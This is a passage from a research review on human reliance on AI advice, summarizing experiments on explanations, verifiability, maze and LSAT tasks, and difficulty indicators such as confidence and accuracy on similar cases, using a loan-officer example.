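With q = 0.7, a rise of five percentage points in acceptance of both right and wrong answers would add two points to joint accuracy. The gain would disappear only if acceptance of wrong answers rose more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong answers rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. This was an exploratory analysis, and the experiment had only 80 people for each display, so it could easily have missed a gain of two points.

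Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, so this delay doesn't include the wait for the text. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with plain explanations and 22% to 24% with the two persuasive kinds, but these differences were not significant. Overall, the results don't support making explanations more persuasive, and the slower decisions weigh against it.

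### Seeing the explanation after the answer

If people see the AI's answer and its explanation together, researchers can't tell which one changed a decision. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two by showing them in stages. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students first answered each puzzle alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. At each stage, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

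In half of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, supplied the answer and a written explanation. In the other half, a neural network trained on such puzzles supplied the answer, and a heatmap showed which parts of the image had most affected that answer.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
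| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose significantly when the students saw the AI's answer, but not when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose significantly only after the explanation. A loan officer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to ask for another document or a colleague's opinion.

The explanations did not help students catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was about 34% before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right.

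These results combine written reasons with heatmaps, and 27 students are too few to rule out a small benefit. The students had also committed to an answer twice before they saw any explanation. They might have used the explanation differently if it had appeared with the AI's answer.

Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested the displays on separate groups of 20 students, who saw all the help at once. The students attempted ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six. Those without AI got 24.6% right, while the groups with AI averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written reasons, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option to its answer made no significant difference.

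### A large gain on logic questions

The same researchers got a very different result with LSAT questions. They randomly assigned 80 students to four groups of 20 and gave each student ten questions. The AI was ChatGPT-5, an OpenAI system from 2025, and the researchers chose six questions that it answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. The table gives percentages, and "corrected" means that the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

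| What students saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Answer and an expert's written reasons | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Answer and the AI's written reasons | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |

Students who saw the AI's reasons did significantly better than every other group and were the only ones to exceed the AI's own score of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit these questions because both the reasons and the arguments are in words. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate the reasons back into shapes and positions.

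The gain over the AI's answer alone was 24 percentage points. About 16 came from students following more right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from their correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Persuasion alone could produce the 16 points but not the other 8, because it would also have made students accept more wrong answers.

Much of the gain was possible because students who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its right answers and scored 11.5 points below the AI. Explanations would help less in a workplace where people already accept most good advice. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't establish complementarity.

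The size of the effect is uncertain too. The figures for correcting wrong answers come from only four questions, so a few unusually helpful explanations could account for much of the difference. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers. That is unlikely for two different measures, so at least one of the figures may be a mistake.

This result contrasts with Bansal and colleagues' finding that adding expert reasons to the AI's answer and confidence did not help people on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues reused expert reasons from that study, and their students did much better with ChatGPT-5's reasons than with the expert ones. Both sets of reasons were written in words, so that alone can't explain the difference. The expert reasons were one or two sentences long, which may have given readers less to check. But the experiment did not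 vary the length or content of the reasons separately from their source, so it can't show what made the AI's reasons more useful.

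## Choosing an explanation that users can check

Explanations add little to accuracy on average, but the written reasons that helped students with LSAT questions suggest that some can help a great deal. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. An explanation can be easy to understand, or show how the AI reasoned, without helping the user decide whether to accept the answer. The paper also argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the small average effect.

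A sudoku puzzle is hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated numbers. A loan decision is harder to check. If the AI's stated reason for a refusal is that the applicant's debts exceed 60% of income, the officer can check that figure against the file. But this doesn't show that the refusal was right, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will default. A bar showing that missed payments counted towards refusal helps even less, because it describes only how the AI reached its answer.

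### When checking is worth the effort

Users who could check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe overreliance as a choice that depends on effort and benefits. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the case alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people choose another option only if they have enough to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

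A simplified calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose the AI is right with probability q, a correct final answer is worth R, and checking always leads to the correct answer. Accepting then earns qR on average, while checking earns R minus the cost of the effort. Checking is the better choice when

cost of checking < (1 − q)R.

When the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, checking is worthwhile if the user would do it for less than 10 cents. When a correct answer pays one cent, that limit falls to 0.2 cents. The explanation also saves effort only if checking takes less work than solving the case alone.

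Vasconcelos and colleagues think Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people little effort. Judging whether a review is positive may have been so easy that an explanation couldn't make it much easier. On the LSAT questions, following the explanation may have taken about as much work as answering the question.

The calculation leaves out the work that can remain after a user discovers that the AI's answer is wrong. In a yes/no decision, the user then knows the right answer, but with four possible answers, three remain, and the user may still have to solve the problem.

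### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on online participants who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

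In the main experiments, participants practised with feedback and then worked through the test mazes without it. Someone choosing exits at random would agree with 25% of the wrong suggestions. The five experiments involved 731 people, and the second and third also reused data from earlier ones.

| Experiment | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, with or without a path | The path clearly reduced overreliance only in large mazes |
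| 2 | 170 | Path drawn on the maze or written as directions | The drawn path led to less overreliance than the directions |
| 3 | 31 | How obvious the path made an error | The most obvious display eliminated overreliance |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Pay offered for mazes with an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes and for drawn paths |

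In the first experiment, people who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path made no detectable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance and also raised joint accuracy, though the accuracy analysis was unplanned.

The benefit in medium mazes is uncertain. The estimate was smaller than for large mazes, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.1 on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no difference. The interval for large mazes was 0.9 to 2.8. Because the intervals overlap, the experiment doesn't show at what maze size the path starts to help.

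The second experiment is the most direct test of how the effort of checking an explanation affects reliance. Directions such as "left, up, right, up" describe the same path as a line on the maze, but the reader has to trace each step. Participants with written directions overrelied more than those with the drawn path, in both medium and large mazes. They did no better than participants with no explanation. The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two formats. They recruited the group with written directions separately and compared it with people from the first experiment.

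In the third experiment, the path either stopped at a wall or turned blue after crossing it. With the blue path, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each received three wrong suggestions. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, and a working system that could mark its errors this reliably could usually avoid them. Still, the result shows that people reject an answer once they know it is wrong, so overreliance here was not a fixed habit.

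The fourth experiment used large mazes and gave each participant both bonuses, one in each half of the session. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid 50 cents. The drawn path again reduced overreliance, which makes the first experiment's main finding more credible.

In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or a smaller amount for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller offer started at 50 credits and rose or fell with each choice until the participant was nearly indifferent between the two options. People gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. These preferences match the cost-benefit account, although 100 credits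 were worth only 10 cents in medium mazes.

The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance when a task is laborious and checking is easy. They don't establish how often real explanations meet these conditions. The researchers designed the paths so that every wrong answer came with a visible error, such as a line through a wall. Feature attributions rarely provide such decisive evidence of a mistake.

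### When the right answer is ambiguous

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested feature attributions and found almost the opposite pattern. Its 200 online participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a real AI's answer before deciding. For 97 participants, the interface also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer.

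The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If a is the share who chose the most popular profession for a biography, its difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8.

The 0.2 is the lowest share the most common answer can have with five professions. If 90% choose "physician", the difficulty is about 0.13, and if 60% do, it is 0.5. A biography on which almost everyone made the same mistake would count as easy, because the score measures how hard it is to choose between answers, not how often people choose correctly.

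The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. In a preliminary study, 12 volunteers' most common answer for each biography had differed from the AI's. Each participant classified nine of the 14 alone and later saw the other five with the AI's wrong answer, mixed with 14 biographies that the AI had got right.

People accepted wrong answers more often on harder biographies. On the easiest ones, participants who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't. This gap closed as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights seemed to increase acceptance of wrong answers slightly. The highlights' effect changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039).

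Other results from the experiment are weaker. The effect of highlights on accuracy did not vary significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118). The researchers also compared acceptance with the choices people had made without AI. The increase did not differ significantly between the groups with and without highlights for easy, medium or hard biographies. Because the analysis covered only wrong advice, it can't show whether highlights raised joint accuracy across all the biographies.

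### Could checkability explain both results?

Difficulty meant effort in the maze experiment and ambiguity in the biography experiment. A larger maze takes more effort, but a patient person can always find the exit. If the line drawn as an explanation goes through a wall, the user can see that it is wrong without knowing the right exit. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but if the text fits both a physician and a surgeon, highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show which is correct.

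Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use such highlights to check the AI only if they already have a fairly firm answer of their own. They cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin, in which feature attributions helped participants rely on the AI more appropriately on a task they knew a lot about, but not on one they knew less about.

This explains the hard cases better than the easy ones. The cost-benefit account predicts that explanations help little when people can easily solve the problem alone, as in the small mazes, and Zhang and colleagues also expected no effect on easy decisions. Yet the easy biographies were the ones where highlights helped. Perhaps there was almost no overreliance to reduce in the small mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had kept only small mazes that all six people in a trial could solve, whereas people accepted some wrong advice even on easy biographies.

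To test whether checkability explains the difference, researchers would have to measure it separately from overreliance. Otherwise, they could call an explanation checkable or uncheckable based only on whether it helped. They could show one group the AI's answers, with and without explanations, and record how quickly and accurately participants judge whether each answer is right. A second experiment with new participants, including a group that sees only the AI's predictions, could then vary both the effort a case takes and its ambiguity. If checkability is the common cause, explanations should reduce overreliance most where they made checking easier for the first group, whether the difficulty comes from effort or ambiguity. Neither the maze experiments nor the biography experiment tested this.

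Designers can still look for evidence that bears directly on the answer. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, gives the example of a path through a maze and also recommends the approach for open-ended factual questions. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with a system's actual users. For hard decisions, Zhang and colleagues propose showing information that professionals already use, such as medical literature, alongside a recommendation. On the loan screen, this could be a link to the bank statement that shows the two missed payments.

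### The information an explanation adds

An explanation can also fail because it contains nothing useful that the user doesn't already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to estimate this from past cases. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each right answer and always makes the best choice. The expected score of this decision-maker after seeing information V is

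R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s).

Here v is what the decision-maker sees in a given case, s is the right answer, a is the decision, and u(a, s) is the score for that decision. If a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, R(V) is the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with V.

Let A be the decision that a person makes without the explanation, and Z the explanation. The useful information in the explanation that the person's decision lacks is then

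R(A, Z) − R(A).

Suppose loan officers who see only the AI's answer decide 80 of 100 applications correctly. In 20 of the 100, the longest bar in the explanation belongs to the applicant's postcode. If officers get only 8 of these 20 right, the ideal decision-maker would reverse their decision whenever the postcode has the longest bar. That gives 12 correct decisions out of 20, plus the 72 that officers get right among the other 80, for a total of 84. The explanation adds 4 points. If officers get 16 of the 20 right, reversing their decisions would do harm, and the bars add nothing. (Both calculations assume the same pattern for approvals and refusals.)

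Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. It can help real people because they don't extract everything that the case contains. It may supply what they missed or prompt them to look at the file again. If X is everything in the file and the officer knows nothing else relevant, the most that can still be gained is R(X) − R(A). When this difference is small, even a very good explanation can help only a little.

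The measure requires past cases with known answers and a record of what people decided in each. Texts and images are harder to handle because each one is unique, so the ideal decision-maker could memorise its answer. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the estimates on cases they had set aside. The results depend partly on how the cases are grouped.

They applied the method to two earlier experiments and calculated how much accuracy had changed when people saw explanations. One was Lai and Tan's experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, in which people had much to gain. Highlighted words and similar reviews each contained roughly a quarter to two fifths of the useful information that people's decisions lacked. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the highlights (95% interval 7 to 13) and by 8 with the similar reviews (4 to 11).

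Highlighting words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't show people which answers are wrong, so the content of the real highlights may explain only a small part of their 10-point gain. Much of the rest probably came from people more often following the AI, which was more accurate than they were.

The other experiment was Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews. Apart from the one-sided explanations of book reviews, its explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit. But they applied it after the results were known, and two experiments are too few to show that it can predict the results of others.

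Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must allow verification to be useful. For instance, telling loan officers that the AI is often wrong doesn't let them verify any particular refusal, but it may help them use their own knowledge better. This is a fair objection to making verifiability a strict requirement. The information measure is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for effort. A drawn path and written directions through a maze contain the same information, so an ideal decision-maker would do equally well with either, but the participants in the maze experiments did not. A bank could use the measure to avoid building explanations where officers have little to gain, but for the explanations it does build, it would still have to find a form that officers can use quickly.

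### Need for cognition

If the effort of checking matters, the effect of an explanation may depend on how a person feels about effort. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thinking "need for cognition", and they measure it with questions such as whether someone prefers complex problems to simple ones. People who score high might study an explanation more closely, or they might gain less from it because they would have checked the answer anyway.

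Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations in large mazes. In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, the difference between people with and without explanations shrank as need for cognition rose. That would fit the idea that people who score high on this trait check the AI's answers even without an explanation, but the idea needs a planned test.

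In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four kinds of explanation. People who scored high and low on a cognitive measure did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or reported mental effort (p = 0.47). When explanations were available, both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, followed by the explanation and then the AI's answer, confidence and accuracy. However, the accuracy test compared the two groups overall, so it doesn't rule out that explanations helped one group more than the other.

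Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined data from 242 people in the loan study and a hiring study. They looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Some participants saw feature attributions for the individual case, and others saw rules or summaries of how the AI worked. Low scorers accepted the wrong answer about 28% of the time with rules or summaries and 11% with attributions. High scorers accepted it 17% of the time with rules or summaries and about 24% with attributions.

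This reversal was only just significant (p = 0.041) and came from 133 decisions. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own statistical model, which implies rates of about 81% and 62% for low scorers in the hiring task. The effect has the same direction in the model, but its size is uncertain. Because the analysis included nobody who saw the AI's advice without an explanation, it can't show that either kind of explanation improves on the advice alone for either group.

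Earlier findings were no more consistent. Cau and Spano describe two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues in which people created music playlists with an AI's recommendations. In the first, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. The second found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived the explanations. The results may have differed because users had to open the explanations in the first experiment but always saw them in the second. A bank that chose explanations for its loan officers by personality score would be relying on very weak evidence. It would learn more by checking which officers catch the AI's errors on past applications.

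## Marking difficult cases

Loan officers who have no quick way to check an explanation might still benefit from a difficulty indicator. To use it well, they need to know whether an application is hard for them, for the AI or for both, so the two difficulties need separate estimates.

### How researchers estimate difficulty

A case is hard for people if they often get it wrong, and hard for the AI if the AI is likely to get it wrong. A case can also feel hard to the person deciding, who may be mistaken about how hard it is.

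Researchers usually estimate how difficult a case is for people by giving it to a group and measuring either how many get it wrong or how much they disagree. A case on which almost everyone makes the same mistake, as in the experiment with biographies, is hard by the first measure but easy by the second. But researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer.

For the AI, researchers usually look at how it divides probability among the possible answers. Confidence is the probability of the answer the AI gives, while uncertainty describes the whole distribution. Suppose an AI that sorts documents gives "payslip" a probability of 45% for two different documents. For the first, it gives "tax return" 40%, so it has nearly narrowed the choice to two types. For the second, it spreads the remaining 55% evenly over three other types. The AI is equally confident in both answers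 but more uncertain about the second document.

Another measure, pointwise V-information, compares the probability a model gives the right answer after seeing the case with the probability given by a model that never sees the case:

log₂ [p(right answer, case seen) / p(right answer, case unseen)].

If 80% of applicants repay and an AI gives a particular applicant an 80% chance of repaying, it has learned nothing from that applicant's file, and the score is zero when the applicant does repay. Low and negative scores mark hard cases. Calculating the score requires knowing whether the applicant repaid, so a bank could use it to sort past applications by difficulty but not to label a new one.

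Researchers measure felt difficulty by asking people how hard a case was or how confident they were. In a small study of income prediction, Ma, Lei and colleagues (*Who Should I Trust*, 2023) found that people's stated confidence was statistically unrelated to their accuracy. An officer's feeling that a case is hard may therefore be a poor guide to whether the officer needs help with it.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

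A bank might want to compare how difficult a case is for the AI with how difficult it is for the bank's officers. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual estimates of difficulty don't allow this comparison.

During training, an AI learns how common each answer is, but researchers often don't tell participants. If 80% of loan applicants repay, the AI may be 80% confident that an applicant with an unremarkable file will repay, while a participant who doesn't know that rate may call the case a toss-up. This gap comes from the participant not knowing the repayment rate, which the researchers could have supplied, rather than from anything in the file.

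The AI's confidence also comes from one model, whereas an error rate comes from a group of people. If 60% of officers judge an application correctly, each may have had a 60% chance of being right. Or 60% may know the applicant's industry and find the case easy, while the others don't know how to judge it. In the second situation, a label based on the group's average would be wrong for every officer.

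Spitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten photographs from a public dataset in which people had named the object and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Three of the photographs had the same accuracy but very different confidence ratings. On two of these, a neural network's confidence was low while people's was medium to high. Confidence also varied widely from person to person on almost every photograph. The examples show that photographs with the same accuracy can differ in how difficult they feel, but ten are too few to establish how common such mismatches are.

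A fairer comparison would express both estimates as this AI's and this officer's chances of being right on this case. Spitzer and colleagues propose an experiment that would partly do this. People and the AI would both give probabilities on yes/no questions, and some participants would learn beforehand how common each answer is.

### What the user should do with a hard case

If the estimates were reliable, the officer's best response would depend on both of them.

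| | Easy for the AI | Hard for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for the officer** | Decide quickly, and look again if the two answers differ | Keep one's own answer |
| **Hard for the officer** | Follow the AI | Get more information or a second opinion, and otherwise follow whichever is more often right on such cases |

The label "difficult case" alone could refer to three of these cells, and an officer who took it to mean "don't trust the AI" would be wrong in the lower left one.

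Knowing which cases are hard for the AI helps less than also knowing which are hard for people. In an invented example, 40 applications are hard for the AI, which gets 60% of them (24) right. Fifteen of the 40 are easy for officers, who get 90% of them right, and the other 25 are hard for officers too, who get 50% right. If officers rely on their own judgement for all 40, they will get 26 right on average (13.5 + 12.5), two more than the AI. If they also know which 25 are hard for them and follow the AI on those, they will get 28.5 right (13.5 + 15). If 30 were hard for both instead of 25, officers would gain nothing by relying on their own judgement for all 40. Xu and colleagues' attempt to route uncertain items to people failed partly for this reason.

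### What people do without a mark

People respond to difficulty even when no label points it out. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked 258 people to plan trips with an AI's help. They varied the task's complexity (how much information participants had to handle) and its uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcome was). When tasks were complex and uncertain, people relied on the AI more, but less appropriately.

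The drop in appropriate reliance suggests that participants relied on the AI without distinguishing well enough between its good and bad advice. Relying more on the AI for hard tasks can still be sensible if it handles them better than people do. Participants' trust in the AI did not change with complexity or uncertainty, so an organisation that only surveyed its staff about trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

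*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) also found that how much people used a model in a college-admissions forecasting task depended on how hard the task was, as well as on how uncertain the model was.

Both results are only indirect evidence about difficulty indicators. They also concern the difficulty of a whole task, whereas a bank needs to tell hard applications from easy ones within the same task.

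### Showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases

None of the experiments described here compared the AI's answer alone with the same answer marked "difficult case", which would be the most direct test of a plain label. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with an experiment that showed people how often the AI had been right on similar cases. On the loan screen, this might read "AI accuracy for similar applicants: 64%. Overall: 80%".

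The task was to predict whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and weekly working hours. The researchers trained an AI that was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the person, to predict whether the AI's answer would be right. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the person's group.

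The tree was not very good at finding errors. It correctly predicted whether the AI was right in 66% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It learned from the AI's own training cases, on which the AI was 90% accurate, so the errors it learned from may have differed somewhat from the AI's errors on new people.

The 272 participants worked in five groups of about 50. They did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned the correct answer after each decision. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

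| What participants saw | Joint accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI (people alone) | 78.0 |
| AI's answer alone | 79.0 |
| Answer, with a note that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5 |

People who saw the accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people without AI. The aid itself added 2.5 percentage points over showing the AI's answer alone. Judging from the spread of scores, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could account for it. Showing the confidence figure added 3.5 points over the answer alone, which makes it the better candidate for space on the screen. Telling people only that the AI is right 80% of the time added almost nothing, as expected, since that figure is the same for every case.

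Participants clearly responded to the figures. Behzad and colleagues modelled how often people followed the AI. The next table gives approximate rates, in per cent, based on their estimates for a typical participant, a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

| AI's answer | Answer alone | With accuracy on similar cases | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (32 cases) | 93 | 97 | 97 |
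| Wrong, with a low figure (4 cases) | 61 | 47 | 49 |
| Wrong, with a high figure (4 cases) | 85 | 91 | 94 |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often if the figure was low and more often if the figure was high. The researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of case, so the two effects partly cancelled out, and neither display significantly reduced overreliance overall. The net effect at a bank would depend on how often its own indicator missed the AI's errors.

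Most of the gain these rates imply comes from people overriding the AI less often on its 32 right answers. This is a reason to tell users when a case is easy for the AI, as well as when it is hard.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases helped them calibrate their trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but the evidence is thin. The differences in how often people followed wrong advice were not significant, and people who saw the confidence figure scored slightly higher overall. The researchers also picked cases where both figures fell on the same side of 80%, so the two displays had little chance to differ.

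The researchers had hoped the tree would also explain why the AI might be wrong, since each group has a description, such as older people in a certain kind of job. But they decided that showing the tree's questions would overwhelm participants, so they displayed only the percentage. The study therefore leaves open whether people would benefit from knowing which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. An officer who saw "often wrong about self-employed applicants" could use what they know about self-employment to interpret the warning, which a percentage doesn't allow.

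### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Accuracy on similar cases concerns only the AI. Ma and colleagues also estimated each participant's chance of being right on each case, which would let an interface tell apart all four cells of the table above. Their participants predicted from five details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The method has four steps:

1. The participant judges 20 cases without help.
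2. A program fits a decision tree to these answers and turns it into if-then rules that imitate the participant.
3. The participant edits any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers, applies the rules to them and checks how many the rules get right.

Closer cases count for more. With cᵢ as 1 if the rules are right on past case i and 0 if they are wrong, the participant's estimated chance of being right is

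(1/10) Σ [wᵢcᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × 0.5], with wᵢ = 2/(2 + dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance between past case i and the new one. A very distant case contributes 0.5, as if the participant would be guessing. Suppose all ten past cases lie at a distance of 0.5, which gives each a weight of 0.8, and the rules are right on seven. The estimate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. If the AI is 60% confident, the participant is the better bet.

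In a trial with 30 people, the edited rules correctly predicted 80.7% of the participants' later decisions, compared with 77.5% for the unedited rules. The difference was not significant, so a bank with records of its officers' past decisions might be able to skip the editing. In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time. A simpler rule, which picked the AI whenever the AI's confidence exceeded 70%, was right 66.7% of the time.

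Ma and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.48 between people's average estimate and their actual accuracy. This shows that the method can identify, to some extent, which people are better at the task. It is weaker evidence that the method can identify which cases a given person finds hard, which is what a difficulty indicator has to convey.

The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups. Everyone judged 20 cases alone, edited their rules and then judged 20 more. Four of the groups had an AI for the second 20 cases, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Another also saw two gauges, showing the estimated chances that the participant and the AI were right, and a sentence stating which was higher. For the other two groups with AI, the interface used these estimates, without showing them, to determine whether participants had to answer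 before seeing the AI's answer, or whether to show the AI's answer at all.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | p-value against answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 72.1 | – |
| Answer and confidence | 72.0 | – |
| Answer and both gauges | 75.8 | 0.078 |
| Person answers first when more likely to be right | 76.7 | 0.027 |
| AI's answer hidden when person more likely to be right | 75.4 | 0.078 |

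All three uses of the estimates brought average accuracy above that of people alone and of the AI alone. Only the version that changed the order beat the confidence figure by a statistically significant margin. The gauges are the actual difficulty indicator here, and their gain of 3.8 points is promising but uncertain. No group saw only the AI's answer from the start of every case, so the experiment can't establish how much the gauges add to that answer alone.

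Room for improvement was also limited. People working alone were right in about 80% of the cases where the AI was right, which implies that they were right in about 54% of the cases where it was wrong. The accuracy ceiling was therefore about 86% (70 + 0.54 × 30), although lucky guesses inflate this figure.

The benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong. People followed wrong answers significantly less often in the two groups where the interface changed the order or hid the answer, and somewhat less often with the gauges (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, none of the three designs significantly changed how often people agreed with it.

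The gauges seemed most useful when the AI was wrong but more than 70% confident. In these cases, people who saw the gauges did significantly better than people who saw only the AI's confidence (p = 0.005). A second source of information should help most here, because the confidence figure is misleading. But there were only two such cases, the same two for every participant, so peculiarities of those profiles could explain much of the result. In the four cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the gauges made no significant difference.

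People who couldn't see the AI's answer did significantly worse than the other two groups when the AI was correct but the interface had estimated that the person was more likely to be right. They were also the only group shown feature attributions, so hiding the answer may not account for the whole difference.

Some participants didn't accept the gauges' estimates of their ability. Of the 59 who saw the gauges, 19 said they followed whichever estimate was higher and 15 said they ignored both. Fourteen doubted that anyone could estimate their ability so easily, and five felt less confident when their own figure was low. People also found the display more complex than the AI's answer and confidence alone. Ma and colleagues warn that overestimating a doctor's ability could give the doctor false confidence in a diagnosis, which an indicator showing only how difficult the case is for the AI would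 be less likely to do.

The confidence figure did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but it was the most successful display in Behzad and colleagues' later one. One likely reason is that the later participants learned the correct answer after every decision and could judge how reliable the figure was, while Ma and colleagues' participants saw the correct answers to only two training examples. The later AI was also slightly more accurate than people alone, and the earlier one slightly less, so following the AI more often was more useful in the later study.

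### Teaching people what they and the AI do well

Estimating how likely each person is to be right on each case takes a lot of data. An alternative that needs less data is to teach users in general terms which cases suit them and which suit the AI, and let them apply this themselves. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tested this kind of guidance.

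One study compared people who saw only the AI's recommendations with people who also saw how uncertain the AI was. Showing the uncertainty did not improve joint accuracy or people's understanding of the AI. When the display was combined with guidance on what people and the AI were each capable of, participants became significantly better at relying on their own judgment when they were right to do so. Joint accuracy also improved, but only somewhat.

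This fits the four-cell table. An uncertainty display shows users which column they are in, and guidance about their own abilities helps them find the row. The study also included a prediction-only group, which Ma and colleagues' experiment lacked. But the gain came from guidance and uncertainty together, so it doesn't establish that guidance would help on its own. It also isn't direct evidence for a difficulty label, since people had to work out for themselves which cases the guidance applied to.

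The researchers had pre-registered their main analyses (recorded them in advance), which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to influence joint accuracy, while people's skill with numbers and their need for cognition did not.

This kind of guidance requires knowing where people and the AI differ. In the deception transcripts that Xu and colleagues studied, for example, people detected social manipulation, while the AI detected suspicious links. A bank could look for similar patterns in the past applications it used to estimate the accuracy ceiling. If officers and the AI fail on the same kinds of application, the bank has little to teach its officers.

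### Showing a cue only when people would go wrong

An officer who sees a difficulty mark on every third application may stop noticing it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, cite an earlier experiment in which people kept relying too much on a system even though the screen constantly displayed its reliability, but changed when they received an additional alert. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore looked for a way to show a cue only when it would make a difference.

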